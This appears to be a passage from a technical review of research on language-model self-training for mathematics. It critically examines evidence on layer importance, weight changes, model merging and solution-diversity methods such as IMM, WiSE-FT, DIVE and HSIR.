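A small change in an important layer can also affect the loss more than a large change in an unimportant one, because the effect is, to a first approximation, the gradient times the distance moved. Suppose an early layer has twice the importance score of a middle layer, which is about the spread of the MATH scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and their weights are of similar size. The early layer's gradients are then about twice as large. If the early layer moves by 3.2 and the middle layer by 3.8, the early layer's change could alter the loss about 1.7 times as much. Most of what the self-trained model learned might therefore be in its critical layers, even though they moved less.

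The weight change is not adjusted for the original size of the weights. All the layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same number of weights, but the typical size of those weights can differ between layers. A change of 3.5 is 3.5% for a layer whose matrix norms add up to 100, and 7% for a layer whose norms add up to 50. Dividing each layer's change by the original sum of its matrix norms would correct for this. Because the peak is small, the correction could move or remove it.

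Yuan and colleagues also give conflicting descriptions of how much the critical layers changed. When presenting the mismatch, they write that these layers receive "minimal updates" and conclude that the model isn't improving its reasoning. When explaining why model merging should help, they write that the same layers "undergo significant changes during self-improvement" and take this as a sign of memorisation. The second description fits the numbers better, since the least-changed layers moved 84% as far as the most-changed. If both small and large changes in the critical layers count as signs of memorisation, the measurements can't show whether it happened.

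It is also unclear which model the self-training charts show. Their layer labels appear every five layers and stop at 20, while those on the importance charts for Qwen2.5-1.5B continue to 25, as expected for a model with 28 layers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, would fit the self-training charts better. If they show this smaller model, the mathematics model used for comparison differed in size as well as training.

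Whichever Qwen model it was, Yuan and colleagues report no layer measurements for Llama2-7B or Llama3-8B, which also lost accuracy outside the training domain.

### Removing whole layers

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) measured each layer's importance more directly in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They set every weight in one layer to zero and tested the model, then repeated this for each layer. The model still runs because every layer adds its result to a copy of its input, so a layer with zeroed weights passes its input on almost unchanged.

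They did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in four versions: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning with checked answers. The tests were 1,000 GSM8K problems, 500 MATH problems, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA.

On math problems, a few layers mattered far more than the rest. Removing layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of 32 in Llama, cut accuracy by 60% to 80% in most versions. The same layers stood out before and after every kind of further training, and at every level of difficulty in MATH. On TriviaQA, apart from the first layers, the largest drop from removing a layer was only 10% to 30%. Removing Qwen's layer 1 or either of Llama's first two layers left the models unable to write coherent text.

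These results agree with Yuan and colleagues about Qwen, where layer 23 of 28 is late, but not about Llama, where layers 15 and 18 of 32 are in the middle. If self-training also changed Llama's middle layers most, it would be changing the layers that matter most for mathematics, contrary to the proposed mismatch. Yet Llama3-8B, a close relative of the model Nepal and colleagues tested, lost accuracy on other datasets after self-training.

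The two methods also give conflicting results for the early layers. The early layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model have lower gradient-based scores than the middle layers for predicting ordinary book text. But removing one of the earliest layers from the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family left that model unable to write ordinary text. The early layers' high scores on MATH may therefore reflect a role in handling any text rather than a special role in reasoning.

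It is also unclear whether the layers that Nepal and colleagues identified are responsible for reasoning in general or mainly for arithmetic. They print answers to a problem that asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The correct answer is 5. Without layer 23, Qwen still plans the solution correctly and finds that Joy reads 0.4 pages a minute, but it then calculates 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also sets up suitable steps, but it calculates 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

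Errors also accumulate over long answers. If removing a layer makes each step fail 15% of the time, the model answers a one-step factual question correctly 85% of the time but gets a six-step solution right only 38% of the time. This could explain part of the gap between mathematics and TriviaQA, but not why particular layers stand out.

To study what the critical layers do, Nepal and colleagues grouped the tokens in a long prompt by the similarity of their internal representations and tracked how the groups changed across layers. In mathematics, the groups differed most from those in the first layer at around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama. These ranges include the critical layers. Nepal and colleagues suggest that these layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. They call the analysis exploratory, and it used only one prompt for each task.

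### Evidence that reasoning uses the middle layers

Bai and colleagues also attribute part of reasoning to the middle layers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many features that researchers can try to interpret. For each layer of Qwen3-4B, they calculated the share of features that matched each of the five skills in their test.

Features for recalling facts and checking work were most common in early and late layers. Features for calculation and following a process step by step became gradually more common in deeper layers. Bai and colleagues suggest that the early and late layers mostly retrieve and check information, while the middle layers transform it.

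This is partly compatible with the importance scores. If checking and recall happen in the early and late layers, those layers could well score highest on MATH. But the middle layers would then be necessary too, so calling them "reasoning-trivial" would be wrong. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that found weaker, unstated reasoning in the middle layers and explicit step-by-step reasoning mainly in the late ones.

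The evidence from features is indirect, however, because the share of a layer's features that match a skill doesn't show how much the model's answers depend on them. A layer with one essential calculation feature could matter more than a layer with fifty that have little effect. Removing the features and testing the model again would show which ones its answers depend on.

### How many weights training changes

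In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. They treated a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only about 6% to 15% unchanged.

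They also looked at SFT on a model's own filtered answers, which is the training that Yuan and colleagues studied.

| Starting model | Training | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same, over repeated rounds | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on outside data | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT | DPO | 81.4% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main factor is how close the training text is to what the model already writes, and that the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning matters less. This supports the view that training on self-generated text should change a model less than training on text from elsewhere. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the models trained on their own answers also differed from those trained on outside data in family and probably in amount of training.

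The share of unchanged weights also depends on rounding. These models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00006 usually disappears when the weight is saved. With the Adam optimizer, a full step is about as large as the learning rate. At a rate of 0.000001, which is common in reinforcement learning, a weight near 0.02 needs around 60 full steps in the same direction before the saved value changes, compared with about three at the rate of 0.00002 that Yuan and colleagues used. A high share of unchanged weights can therefore mean that training moved them too little to record, and self-training at a higher learning rate might change many more weights.

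These counts conflict with the doubtful table by Bai and colleagues, in which about 98% of the weights changed under both methods. Stricter counting might explain part of the gap. But the table also gives the share of changed weights in the normalisation layers, which control the size of each layer's numbers, as 55.23% for all three trained models. This is another match too close for separate training runs. Perhaps Bai and colleagues compared the models with a different version of the starting model, so that most of the differences existed before training. The counts by Mukherjee and colleagues cover many models and are more reliable.

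Those counts also bear on the idea that useful training must act on early and late layers. Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer, one trained with DPO and the other with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. In both, the changed weights were spread almost evenly across the layers, except for the normalisation layers, which had almost no changes. If reinforcement learning does protect other abilities better than SFT, as several studies suggest, it seems to do so without concentrating its changes on the layers that Yuan and colleagues call critical. However, the counts don't measure how far the weights moved, so those distances could still be uneven across layers.

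### Freezing and restoring layers

Even precise measurements of where the weights changed couldn't show that those changes caused the losses. Brief SFT might separately cause both a peak in weight change in the middle layers and lower scores outside the training domain. To find the cause, researchers would have to intervene on the layers, for example by restoring the original weights in some of them after training or freezing those layers during training.

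The table shows which results to expect from such experiments if the changes in the middle layers cause the losses, and which to expect if only the total amount of change matters.

| Experiment | If middle-layer changes are the cause | If the total amount of change is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the original middle layers | Scores elsewhere largely recover | Scores recover only partly |
| Restore early and late layers that moved by the same total amount | Little recovery | About as much recovery as from restoring the middle layers |
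| Put only the trained middle layers into the original model | Most of the losses appear | Smaller losses, much the same whichever layers the researchers use |
| Freeze the middle layers during training | Few or no losses | Losses shrink in line with the total change |

Restoring the middle layers wouldn't be enough evidence on its own, because undoing any large part of the training might help. The second experiment controls for this. In-domain scores would also help test whether the middle layers hold memorised solutions. If they do, restoring those layers should remove much of the gain on the training questions but less of any gain on new ones.

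The layers of a trained model have adjusted to each other, so a model that mixes old and new layers could do badly for that reason alone. Freezing some layers can also make the others change more. Repeating the experiments with randomly chosen sets of layers would show how large these effects are.

Merchant and colleagues froze part of BERT to find out how many layers had to change for it to learn each task. Mukherjee and colleagues ran a related test on individual weights. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then retrained the original model with all the other weights frozen. The two trained models were almost identical, and the partly frozen one did slightly better, scoring 72.2% on mathematics after training with PRIME, compared with 69.8% for the other. Training therefore didn't need to change the frozen weights. But the test doesn't show which layers hold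 what the model learned, because the weights that changed were in all of them.

Yuan and colleagues do not report freezing or restoring whole layers. The closest remedies they tried were merging each layer according to its importance score and masking some of the weights during training.

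## Attempts to keep the gains without the losses

If an explanation for the losses is right, removing the supposed cause should prevent them. Researchers have tried moving a self-trained model's weights back toward their original values, training on more varied solutions, and collecting more solutions to hard questions.

### Averaging with the original model

Yuan and colleagues propose iterative model merging (IMM). Each round has four steps:

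1. The current model generates solutions, and the researchers train it on the correct ones, as in plain self-training.
2. They calculate how much each weight changed during this training.
3. They undo a random share of the changes and enlarge the rest to compensate, a technique called DARE.
4. They average the result with the original model. The averaged model then starts the next round.

If the share undone is $p$, they divide the remaining changes by $1-p$. With $p=0.5$, a weight that moved by 0.04 has an even chance of ending up 0.08 from where it started or not moving at all, so the average change is still 0.04. The paper doesn't give the value of $p$. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the weights at the start of the round and $\hat\delta$ for the changes after step 3. The new model is

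$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\theta_0+(1-\alpha)(\theta+\hat\delta).$$

Yuan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two models equal weight.

Repeated averaging with the original weights limits how far the model can drift. If each round of training moves a weight by 0.04 in the same direction, then, leaving aside the random dropping, the averaged weight is 0.02 from its original value after the first round. The second round takes it to 0.06 and averaging brings it back to 0.03, and the third takes it to 0.07 and then back to 0.035. Without averaging, it would be 0.12 away after three rounds. With averaging, it never gets further than 0.04 from the original, however many rounds follow. The effect of older rounds also fades, so that after three rounds the weight includes half of the third round's change, a quarter of the second's and an eighth of the first's.

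These are the first-round scores, in per cent.

| Model | Test | Original | Plain SFT | IMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 63.0 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
| | MATH | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| | SAT-Math | 75.0 | 50.0 | 68.8 |
| | MAWPS | 90.0 | 85.9 | 89.4 |
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 55.1 | 53.4 | 61.2 |
| | MATH | 16.1 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| | SAT-Math | 53.1 | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| | MAWPS | 90.8 | 80.1 | 89.5 |

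Averaging restored most of the accuracy lost on SAT-Math and MAWPS after plain self-training, though no score on either test rose above the original model's. This recovery doesn't show why accuracy fell, because the averaged model is halfway between the original and self-trained models. Some recovery would be expected whether the cause was memorising, forgetting or a change in answer style.

On GSM8K, both models scored higher with the average of their original and trained weights than with either set alone. Training may have moved the weights in a useful direction but too far. For example, if a weight starts 0.02 below its best value for GSM8K and training raises it by 0.05, the trained weight is 0.03 too high, while the average is only 0.005 too high.

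If this is what happened, fewer training passes or a lower learning rate might have worked as well as merging. Yuan and colleagues report neither comparison. They tried gradient clipping and a method they call gradient decay, and the scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed within four points of plain SFT. But these methods are poor substitutes for a lower learning rate, because if the researchers used the Adam optimizer, shrinking all the gradients would hardly have changed how far the weights moved.

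Yuan and colleagues also tested two remedies for model collapse: mixing in some data from earlier rounds and accumulating all of it. Models trained either way still lost accuracy on most of the out-of-domain tests. Neither remedy could have prevented the first-round losses, because there was no earlier generated data to add.

### Where averaging fails

IMM's later rounds were less successful for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the scores of the averaged models, in per cent.

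| Model | Test | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SVAMP | 77.7 | 69.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| | ASDiv | 82.8 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 73.4 |
| | MathQA | 62.5 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 53.4 |
| | MMLU-STEM | 53.6 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama2-7B | SVAMP | 39.6 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| | ASDiv | 51.9 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 52.7 |

Llama2-7B kept its original accuracy on both sets of word problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended 13 points below its original score on SVAMP and about nine points below on ASDiv and MathQA. It preserved its reasoning ability only on MMLU-STEM, although Yuan and colleagues write that IMM preserves it on these datasets. In the second round, averaging lowered the model's ASDiv score from 64.8% to 59.6%.

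Averaging can also remove improvements, because IMM does not distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. Averaging undid most of Qwen2.5-0.5B's large gains on SVAMP and ASDiv, probably by bringing back the model's old answer format.

The most striking failure came when Yuan and colleagues applied IMM to models trained on a teacher's solutions. Training lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MAWPS score from 90.0% to 72.8%, and averaging lowered it further to 24.5%, though it raised the model's GSM8K score from 54.4% to 71.6% and its SVAMP score from 54.1% to 61.2%.

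Yuan and colleagues suggest that MAWPS differs from the other datasets and that small models have too little spare capacity to merge well. But the same model scored 89.4% on MAWPS when they merged it after self-training, so neither its size nor the test can fully explain the low score. Training on the teacher's solutions may have moved the weights so far that the midpoint between the two models worked badly, but then the averaged model would probably have done badly on other word problems too. It solved 61% of SVAMP, and MAWPS should not be so much harder, which again points to the form of the answers or the marking.

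In defending the method, they also write that the averaged 1.5B model beat both the original and the trained model on five out-of-domain datasets. The accompanying table shows this for only two, SAT-Math and MMLU-STEM. The averaged model scored below the original on MAWPS, SVAMP and MathQA.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the averaging weight for Llama2-7B trained on the teacher's solutions. The table shows some of the scores they report, in per cent.

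| Reported $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.7 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| MAWPS | 64.4 | 69.0 | 76.6 | 64.3 | 57.2 |

In this table, $\alpha$ is probably the trained model's share, although the equation defines it as the original model's share. Under the equation, the averaged model at $\alpha = 0.9$ should score close to the original's 3.6% on GSM8K and 64.1% on MAWPS, but it scores close to the trained model's 49.2% and 55.1%. Both definitions give the same model at $\alpha = 0.5$.

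For this model, an equal average lost about ten of the points that training had added on GSM8K but gained more than 20 on MAWPS. Intermediate mixes of the two models scored highest on MAWPS, well above either model alone, which fits the idea that training moved the model in a useful direction but went too far.

### Treating layers differently

IMM also bears on the claim that self-training does harm because it changes the wrong layers. An equal average halves the change in every layer, so in the first round the middle layers still change most, in the same proportion to the other layers. Scores outside the training domain recovered anyway, so the recovery didn't require shifting the changes to different layers. Changes in the middle layers could still have caused the losses, since averaging shrinks those too, but the result is equally consistent with harm from the total amount of change.

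Yuan and colleagues ran a more direct test by letting important layers keep more of their change. They multiplied each layer's change by the ratio of its importance score to the average score, so a layer with twice the average importance kept twice as much of its change as in uniform merging. This should have helped if the mismatch caused the losses.

| Merging | GSM8K | MATH | SAT-Math | MAWPS |
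|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every layer | 44.2 | 27.4 | 56.2 | 3.4 |
| Weighted by importance | 44.2 | 27.5 | 49.3 | 2.1 |

The weighted version was no better in the training domain and somewhat worse outside it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the importance scores fit the training dataset too closely, or that layers merged to different degrees no longer work well together. The result is weak evidence against the mismatch explanation. The table doesn't include the model's name, but the scores match those of Qwen2.5-0.5B elsewhere in the paper. The model's MAWPS scores are too low to be a measure of its arithmetic.

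Masking some of the weights during training helped Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly. Its first-round scores were higher than with plain SFT by 1.7 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on MATH, 1.1 on MAWPS and 6.2 on SAT-Math. The SAT-Math gain amounts to two questions if the test had 32. The paper gives a setting of 0.3 for the mask but doesn't explain how the weights were selected. The small gains could come from changing less of the model rather than from protecting particular weights.

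Yuan and colleagues also report that the early and late layers accounted for a larger share of the change in IMM's later rounds, and they interpret this as the model learning to reason more generally. The model they measured, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored lower on SVAMP, ASDiv and MathQA after the third round than after the first.

### Averaging with an early checkpoint

In 2022, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed averaging a fine-tuned model with the original, a method they called WiSE-FT. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that WiSE-FT improved accuracy outside the training domain without lowering accuracy inside it. The first round of IMM is WiSE-FT with random dropping added.

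Dang and colleagues trained Google's small Gemma-2-2B model and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten passes on solutions to reworded GSM8K and MATH questions. The models didn't write these solutions themselves. As training went on, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The models were putting most of their probability on a single reasoning trace for each question. To restore variety, the researchers averaged the latest weights with those saved after the first pass, instead of with the original model. With a suitable balance between the two, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the latest checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one.

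To explain why pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions, they consider how a model's chances vary between questions. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one attempt at a question is correct. For $k\geq 2$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k]\le 1-\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}.$$

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each question on every attempt, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with four attempts the first model solves about 94% of the questions and the second still solves only 50%. The variance of $\rho$, the chance of solving a given question in one attempt, is zero for the first model and 0.25 for the second, which lowers the upper bound on pass@4 from 94% to 75%.

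Long SFT raised average accuracy but pushed the models toward the second pattern. Sampling at a high temperature evened out the chances but lowered average accuracy. Averaging the weights evened out the chances and raised average accuracy, so higher accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety. Reinforcement learning also reached higher scores with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from either checkpoint.

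Dang and colleagues report one test that they call out-of-distribution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a broad set of mathematics, science and programming questions with answers by DeepSeek-R1, then tested it on competition problems from AIME 2024. Averaging the last checkpoint with one from the third of five training passes raised both pass@1 and pass@k. This is only limited evidence about performance in other domains, because AIME 2024 has just 30 problems and the training set already contained mathematics.

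Comparing the effects of averaging with an early checkpoint and averaging with the original model could help explain the losses that Yuan and colleagues found. The early checkpoint has probably already learned the new answer format, which the original model hasn't. Averaging with the early checkpoint would then leave any losses caused by the format in place but could still undo damage from later passes. Neither group ran this comparison on a model trained on its own solutions.

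### Choosing more varied solutions

Changing the training data is another way to preserve variety. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained Mistral-7B for up to six rounds on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions, using DPO with an added SFT term. Ordinary training of this kind made the model's output less varied in each round. The loss was largest on easy questions. One measure of variety among correct solutions fell by 43.8% on questions the model solved more than 80% of the time, compared with 19.7% on the hardest questions.

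Unlike ordinary training, DIVE keeps the solutions from all earlier rounds in the pool and selects training solutions for variety. A filter first removes solutions that are very unlike the others, because selecting for variety alone favoured bad solutions and could lower accuracy. The method then adds solutions one at a time, choosing the one that makes the selected set most varied.

The table compares the two methods with 50 samples per question in each round. The variety scores are for correct solutions, and each row comes from the best of the six rounds.

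| Dataset | Method | Distinct n-grams | Sentence-BERT diversity | pass@1 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| | DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH | Ordinary | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| | DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Variety increased by 13% to 45%, while accuracy hardly changed. The method selects solutions using these same two measures, but variety also rose on measures it didn't use, including the number of different equation sequences in GSM8K solutions.

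The pass@50 scores count against the idea that this kind of variety preserves useful methods. If DIVE had kept ways of solving problems that ordinary training lost, the model should have solved more questions in 50 attempts. On GSM8K there was almost no room to improve, but on MATH there was plenty, and the score fell by two points. That fall could be chance, because the test seems to have had only 500 questions, which would make the standard error about 2.2 points. Qin and colleagues give the size of the test set as 5,000, but all the MATH scores they report are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 questions.

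Another comparison supports the theory that solutions lost in one round are hard to get back. Qin and colleagues let the pool grow from 10 to 60 solutions per question over the six rounds, either by keeping old solutions or by drawing a larger set of new ones each round. Keeping old solutions produced more variety, even though it used only 60 samples per question in total instead of 210.

Qin and colleagues tested each model only on the dataset it had trained on, so DIVE has not shown that variety protects a model on other kinds of question.

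### Recovering solutions to hard questions

Hard questions tend to drop out of self-training because the model rarely solves them. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, found this with MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Qwen2.5-7B failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of the roughly 8,300 questions. Their method, HSIR, takes correct solutions from failed attempts and filters out repetitive ones.

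The recovery step finds failed traces that stated the right answer before moving on to a wrong one. It cuts each trace at that point, has the model write its final answer up to five times, and keeps the correct ones. About 70% of the MedQA questions with no correct solution in ten attempts had at least one such trace.

HSIR detects repetitive solutions using the vector of numbers that a middle layer of the model produces for each token. If many of these vectors are alike, the solution probably repeats itself. The score is based on the logarithm of a determinant, which falls as the vectors become more similar. For two vectors of length one with cosine similarity $c$, and leaving out some adjustments, the determinant is $1-c^2$, which is 1 when their similarity is 0, 0.19 when it is 0.9 and 0 when the vectors are identical. HSIR discards solutions that score more than half a standard deviation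 below the average for their question. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this can remove steps of a proof that look alike but are all necessary.

Before self-training began, each model was trained on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 so that it would write long traces. The SFT version of HSIR restarts from the base model each round and trains on those 1,000 solutions together with the newly generated ones. The preference version continues from the previous round's model. These are MedQA scores after each of three rounds, in per cent.

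| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Start of self-training | 38.1 | 62.5 |
| STaR, one attempt per question | 36.0, 37.8, 38.5 | 61.2, 61.0, 61.6 |
| SFT, ten attempts per question | 41.6, 42.8, 45.5 | 64.2, 65.3, 65.3 |
| HSIR with SFT | 45.3, 46.5, 46.6 | 67.3, 67.9, 68.7 |
| Ordinary preference training | 39.0, 41.1, 43.9 | 64.3, 63.2, 60.6 |
| HSIR with preference training | 48.3, 49.1, 50.9 | 67.3, 68.6, 70.5 |

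STaR lowered the smaller model's score in the first round, and ordinary preference training left the larger model below its starting point after the third. Both losses were on the kind of question the models had trained on. HSIR had the highest score in every round. Restarting from the base model can't explain its lead over the other SFT methods, because the researchers restarted those too.

When Zhong and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovering solutions raised the first-round MedQA score from 41.6% to 44.5%, and filtering raised it to 42.7%. Using both raised it to 45.3%. On GSM8K, recovery added one point and filtering added 1.6. Giving the model the correct answer as a guide, much as STaR's hints do, didn't raise either score above that of ordinary SFT with ten attempts.

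The recovered solutions aren't necessarily well reasoned. In one example from the paper, the model must choose a long-term treatment from four options. It wavers between C and D, writes that "perhaps the answer is D", and finally answers C. The correct option is D, so HSIR cuts the trace after the guess and keeps it as a correct solution. With only four options, a trace that covers several will often mention the right one. This may be why recovery helped more on MedQA than on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers.

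Part of the improvement may come from the model finishing more of its answers. Responses longer than 4,096 tokens were cut off, and any response without a readable answer counted as wrong. HSIR shortened Qwen2.5-1.5B's average response on MedQA from 1,779 tokens to 1,064 in the first round, so fewer responses probably reached the limit.

The gains also depended on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. With them, one round of HSIR with SFT raised Qwen2.5-3B's MedQA score from 49.0% to 55.7%. When the model wrote the 1,000 starting solutions itself, guided by three DeepSeek-R1 examples, its score rose only from 48.7% to 50.2%. Ordinary SFT with ten attempts reached 49.8% from the same start, about five fewer correct answers than HSIR.

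### HSIR on other subjects

Zhong and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on subjects it hadn't trained on. They trained it on MedQA and tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. They also trained it on GSM8K and tested it on MedQA, which changes both the subject and answer format. The scores are percentages after each round.

| Training and test | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
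|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, then GPQA | Ordinary preference training | 23.66 | 22.55 | 22.54 |
| | HSIR | 28.79 | 31.70 | 34.60 |
| GSM8K, then MedQA | Ordinary preference training | 52.63 | 48.39 | 41.32 |
| | HSIR | 53.49 | 53.57 | 53.47 |

The drop in GPQA score under ordinary training is too small to be good evidence of a real decline. The scores are consistent with GPQA's 448-question main set, which would mean the model went from 106 correct answers to 101. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so some responses probably had no readable answer. HSIR's rise from 28.79% to 34.60% amounts to 26 more correct answers, which is stronger evidence of a real change, though part of the rise could come from the model finishing more of its answers.

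The decline on MedQA is much clearer. Over two further rounds of ordinary preference training on grade-school mathematics, the model answered 144 fewer of the 1,273 questions correctly. Training with HSIR used the same mathematics questions and answer format, but the model's MedQA score stayed level, so a habit of ending with a number probably doesn't explain the decline. Ordinary training may instead have made the model's responses to unfamiliar questions more repetitive, so that more of them hit the length limit. Response lengths on MedQA would help to check this, but the paper doesn't report them for this comparison.

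These results come from the preference version of HSIR, so restarting from the base model does not explain them. The paper gives no scores from before self-training, so it is unclear whether HSIR improved the model on these subjects overall or only reversed an earlier loss. Zhong and colleagues attribute HSIR's better results outside the training domain to the more diverse solutions that the recovery step collects. But they tested the recovery step and the filter separately only inside the training domain, so the filter could be responsible instead. Training on GSM8K with one part at a time and testing on MedQA would show which part prevents the decline.
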